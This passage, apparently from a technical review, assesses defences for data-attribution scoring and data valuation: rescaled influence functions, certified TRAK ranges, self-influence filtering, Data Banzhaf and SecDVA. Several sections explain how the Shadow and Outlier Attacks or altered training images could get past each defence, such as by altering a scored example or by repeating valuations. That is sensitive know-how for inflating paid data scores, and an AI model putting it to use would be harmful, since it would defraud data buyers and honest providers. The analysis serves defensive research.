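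They tested the rescaled predictions on five two-class tasks with photographs, emails and sounds, using logistic regression on features computed in advance. They removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, chosen at random, by similarity or by influence, and retrained. The rescaled predictions were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, whereas the ordinary ones were usually too small. For photographs of cats and dogs, ordinary influence ranked some groups in the wrong order. The correction matters less when the examples far outnumber the features or when large weights are strongly penalized, since leverage is then low. The correction was less accurate for the sound recordings than for the other tasks.

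Their poisoning test used 9,600 photographs of cars and trucks, each described by 2,048 features. They took a test photograph, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training set. They then predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that photograph, and compared the predictions with the actual change. Ordinary influence functions underestimated the change, while the rescaled predictions were much closer.

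A model with many features can fit one wrong label without changing its other predictions much. The mislabeled example then has a small training gradient, even though the model's prediction for it depends heavily on having trained on it. In linear regression, dividing an example's training error by one minus its leverage gives exactly the error it would have if the model had never trained on it. An example with a training error of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.9 would therefore have an error of 1. Suppose a poisoned photograph has an ordinary score of 1 and a leverage of 0.9, while a normal one has a score of 3 and a leverage of 0.1. Dividing the scores in the same way changes them to 10 and 3.3, so a reviewer working down the list reaches the poisoned photograph first.

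A higher score helps a developer who is looking for poisoned data, but it costs money if the developer pays for high scores. The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is never below 1 and is largest for the most unusual examples. In the earlier regression with 25 examples, the altered one has leverage $h_i = 0.086$. Multiplying by the factor raises the predicted harm of removing it from 0.049 to 0.054, closer to the true 0.056. But it widens the altered example's lead over the identical old examples from 45% to 53%.

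Rescaled scores could still help settle disputes over whether an inflated score reflects real influence, because they predict, without retraining, the effect of removing a point. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect them to be a secure general defence against poisoning. Their test also used a wrong label, whereas the Shadow and Outlier Attacks keep the labels correct.

### Certified ranges for TRAK scores

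If a developer knew how far a score could move when the training data changed, it could pay only for differences too large for such changes to reverse. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* calculates a range for each score. It writes the TRAK score as $\phi(v)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$, where $Q$ is the average of $\phi(z_j)\phi(z_j)^\top$ over the training examples, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Each range is meant to contain the score for every training distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. The distance is the average amount the examples would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. If two examples' ranges don't overlap, the method certifies their order.

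The result depends on how the developer measures a training example's movement. Suppose the features have two directions, and $Q$ has 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal. A typical validation example has features $(1,\,0.01)$. If a training example moves by 0.01 in the first direction, its score changes by 0.01. The same movement in the second direction changes the score by $0.01\times0.01/0.0001=1$, a hundred times as much. Euclidean distance treats both movements as equal, so a range based on it has to allow for the larger change in every direction.

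The paper's main experiment took a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet and trained only its final layer on CIFAR-10, a total of 5,130 parameters. The largest eigenvalue of $Q$, which measures how much the features vary in the direction of greatest spread, was about 271,000 times the smallest. The Euclidean ranges were so wide that they certified none of the ranking pairs. The proposed alternative, the natural distance, divides each movement by the typical spread in its direction:

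$$d(z,z')=\sqrt{\big(\phi(z)-\phi(z')\big)^\top Q^{-1}\big(\phi(z)-\phi(z')\big)}$$

In the example, the two movements now have lengths of 0.01 and 1, which match their effects on the score. The resulting range is

$$\phi(v)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)\;\pm\;2\,\epsilon\,R\,\sqrt{s(v)\,s(z)}$$

where $s(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$ is the self-influence and $R$ is the square root of the largest self-influence in the training set. These ranges certified 68.7% of the pairs.

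The comparison with 0% overstates the advantage of the natural distance. For the same $\epsilon$, the natural distance allows much less movement in the sensitive directions, so the two percentages cover different sets of changes. The text also doesn't give the $\epsilon$ used for the 68.7%, which matters because any method can certify more pairs when less movement is allowed.

The published constants limit how large this $\epsilon$ could be. A score has magnitude at most $\sqrt{s(v)\,s(z)}$, so its range includes zero once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/(2R)$. The reported sensitivity constant of 1.01 million implies that $R$ is at least about 71. All ranges therefore include zero when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.007, and no pair is certified, except perhaps for highly unusual test images whose self-influence the algorithm caps. With the same $R$, a provider who altered 100 of 11,000 images could reach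 that limit by moving each one a natural distance of about 0.8, only about 1% of the length of the most unusual training example under the same measure.

### Small changes to pixels and large changes to features

An invisible perturbation may easily exceed this limit. Koh and Liang's barely altered photographs and the feature-collision poisons both show that small pixel changes can move an image's features a long way. The natural distance is even larger if the features move in a direction in which ordinary data hardly varies. In the ResNet-18 experiment, two movements of the same Euclidean length could have natural distances that differ by a factor of about 520, the square root of 271,000.

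The features in the experiment are gradients of the loss, so an Outlier Attack would change them just by lowering the model's confidence in the correct label. The paper measures distances between features but doesn't test how far a small pixel change moves a feature. To learn whether the attacks fall outside the guarantee, a developer would have to measure the natural distance between images before and after manipulation.

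An even larger gap is that each range is calculated with the features of $z$ and $v$ held fixed while the distribution of training data changes around them. The range therefore limits how much other people's changes can affect an honest provider's score, but not how much a provider can raise the score of $z$ by altering $z$ itself. Such a change can raise the score by up to $\sqrt{s(v)}$ times the natural distance moved, and this limit doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. An altered example could therefore take a paid place from an honest one whose score stays well inside its certified range.

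The TRAK ranges also keep the feature calculation fixed, but a network trained on altered images may learn different features. For convex models such as logistic regression, the paper derives another range that accounts for changes in the trained parameters. That range still assumes the example being scored stays the same.

### Flagging examples with high self-influence

High self-influence widens an example's certified range, and it can also be a warning sign of a wrong label. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* tests this by changing the labels of 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Self-influence reached an AUROC of 0.970, meaning a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time. The top 20% of images by self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones.

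Of the 10,000 images in that top 20%, about 4,700 were mislabelled and 5,300 were clean. A developer who paid for none of them would leave nearly one in eight clean images unpaid. Checking the labels by hand would clear the clean images, but it would also clear the Outlier Attack's images.

The attacks may also raise self-influence much less than wrong labels do. The mislabelled images had 5.12 times the average self-influence of the clean ones. By the earlier normal-distribution estimate, the Shadow Attack could have achieved its result on ResNet-18 with scores only about 17% more spread out than everyone else's. If the spread grows with the square root of self-influence, that would take only about 37% more self-influence. A filter sensitive enough to catch such images would also flag many unusual but unmanipulated photographs.

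A strict cap on self-influence would at least limit every score, since no score can exceed $\sqrt{s(v)\,s(z)}$. Most scores for unmanipulated images are probably far below this limit, because few training gradients point in the same direction as the validation gradient. A Shadow attacker could therefore keep an image's self-influence constant and still raise its score by turning its gradient toward the validation gradient.

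Removing the highest-scoring examples doesn't always hurt the model. On MNIST, it made the loss on test images rise 2.1 times as fast as removing random examples did. But on CIFAR-10, it did not consistently reduce accuracy, and the paper suggests that many of the removed examples were outliers, ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Reducing noise with the Banzhaf value

A developer could also choose a score that random variation in training is less likely to disturb. Data Banzhaf applies the Banzhaf value, which appeared earlier as a defence against copies, to training examples:

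$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

Data Banzhaf weights all subsets of the training data equally, and no other fixed set of weights averages out more independent noise. Data Shapley gives more weight to very small and very large subsets, and leave-one-out uses only one subset.

Suppose that there are ten training examples and that random variation changes each model's accuracy independently, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A leave-one-out score compares two models, so its noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The equivalent figure is 0.22 points for the Shapley value and 0.06 points for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is also easy to estimate, because every model contributes to the estimate for every example. The developer trains models on random subsets and compares the average performance of those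 that include an example with that of those that don't.

When a dataset has many examples, most subsets contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf value measures an example's usefulness to a model trained on less data than the one the developer will deploy. Reducing random noise also doesn't stop an altered image's Banzhaf value from rising if the image actually improves performance on the validation set. None of the five settings in the main experiments on the Shadow and Outlier Attacks used Data Banzhaf.

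### Securing the computation

*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) addresses cheating during the valuation itself. A buyer wants to know how much a dataset would improve its model before paying for it, but the seller doesn't want to reveal the data, nor the buyer its model or test examples. SecDVA splits these inputs into random-looking shares, so that the buyer and seller can calculate the value together without seeing each other's inputs. A trading platform supplies random numbers for the calculation. The protocol detects cheating by the buyer or the seller and stops, but it requires the platform to follow the rules and not collude with either side.

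Before the valuation, the seller publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the seller to one dataset without revealing its contents. The protocol then checks that the seller uses that dataset. For 32 megabytes of data, the check took 2.09 milliseconds, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier method based on standard hashing.

To keep the rest affordable, SecDVA estimates the effect of training without running it. Let $\Delta_D$ be the estimated parameter change from training on the seller's data and $\Delta_T$ the change from training on the buyer's test data. The value depends on how much of the first change points in the direction of the second:

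$$\frac{\langle\Delta_D,\Delta_T\rangle}{\|\Delta_T\|^2}$$

In unencrypted tests that moved between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five datasets in each direction, the estimated values correlated at about 0.84 and 0.86 with a reference measure of usefulness. For ViT-Tiny, the smallest model tested, the secure version took 8,572 seconds and 6,674 gigabytes of communication to compute the parameter change for CIFAR-100, using only the model's last attention layer.

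The commitment stops a seller from having one dataset valued and delivering another, but the seller can still alter its photographs before committing to them. The experiments included no manipulated data. The formula doesn't divide by the length of $\Delta_D$, so doubling this change doubles the value. The change depends on the gap between the labels and the model's outputs, so images the model predicts poorly could raise the value if the change they produce is in a useful direction.

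Secrecy makes such images harder to design. A Shadow attacker would have to imitate a model and guess at test data it can't see, and an Outlier attacker would need some other way to query the model, such as a public service that runs it. But the buyer can't inspect the photographs before it receives the valuation. SecDVA also reveals the final value to the seller. If the market allows repeated valuations, a seller could submit one altered version after another and keep the changes that raise the price, though each attempt would take more than two hours of computation.
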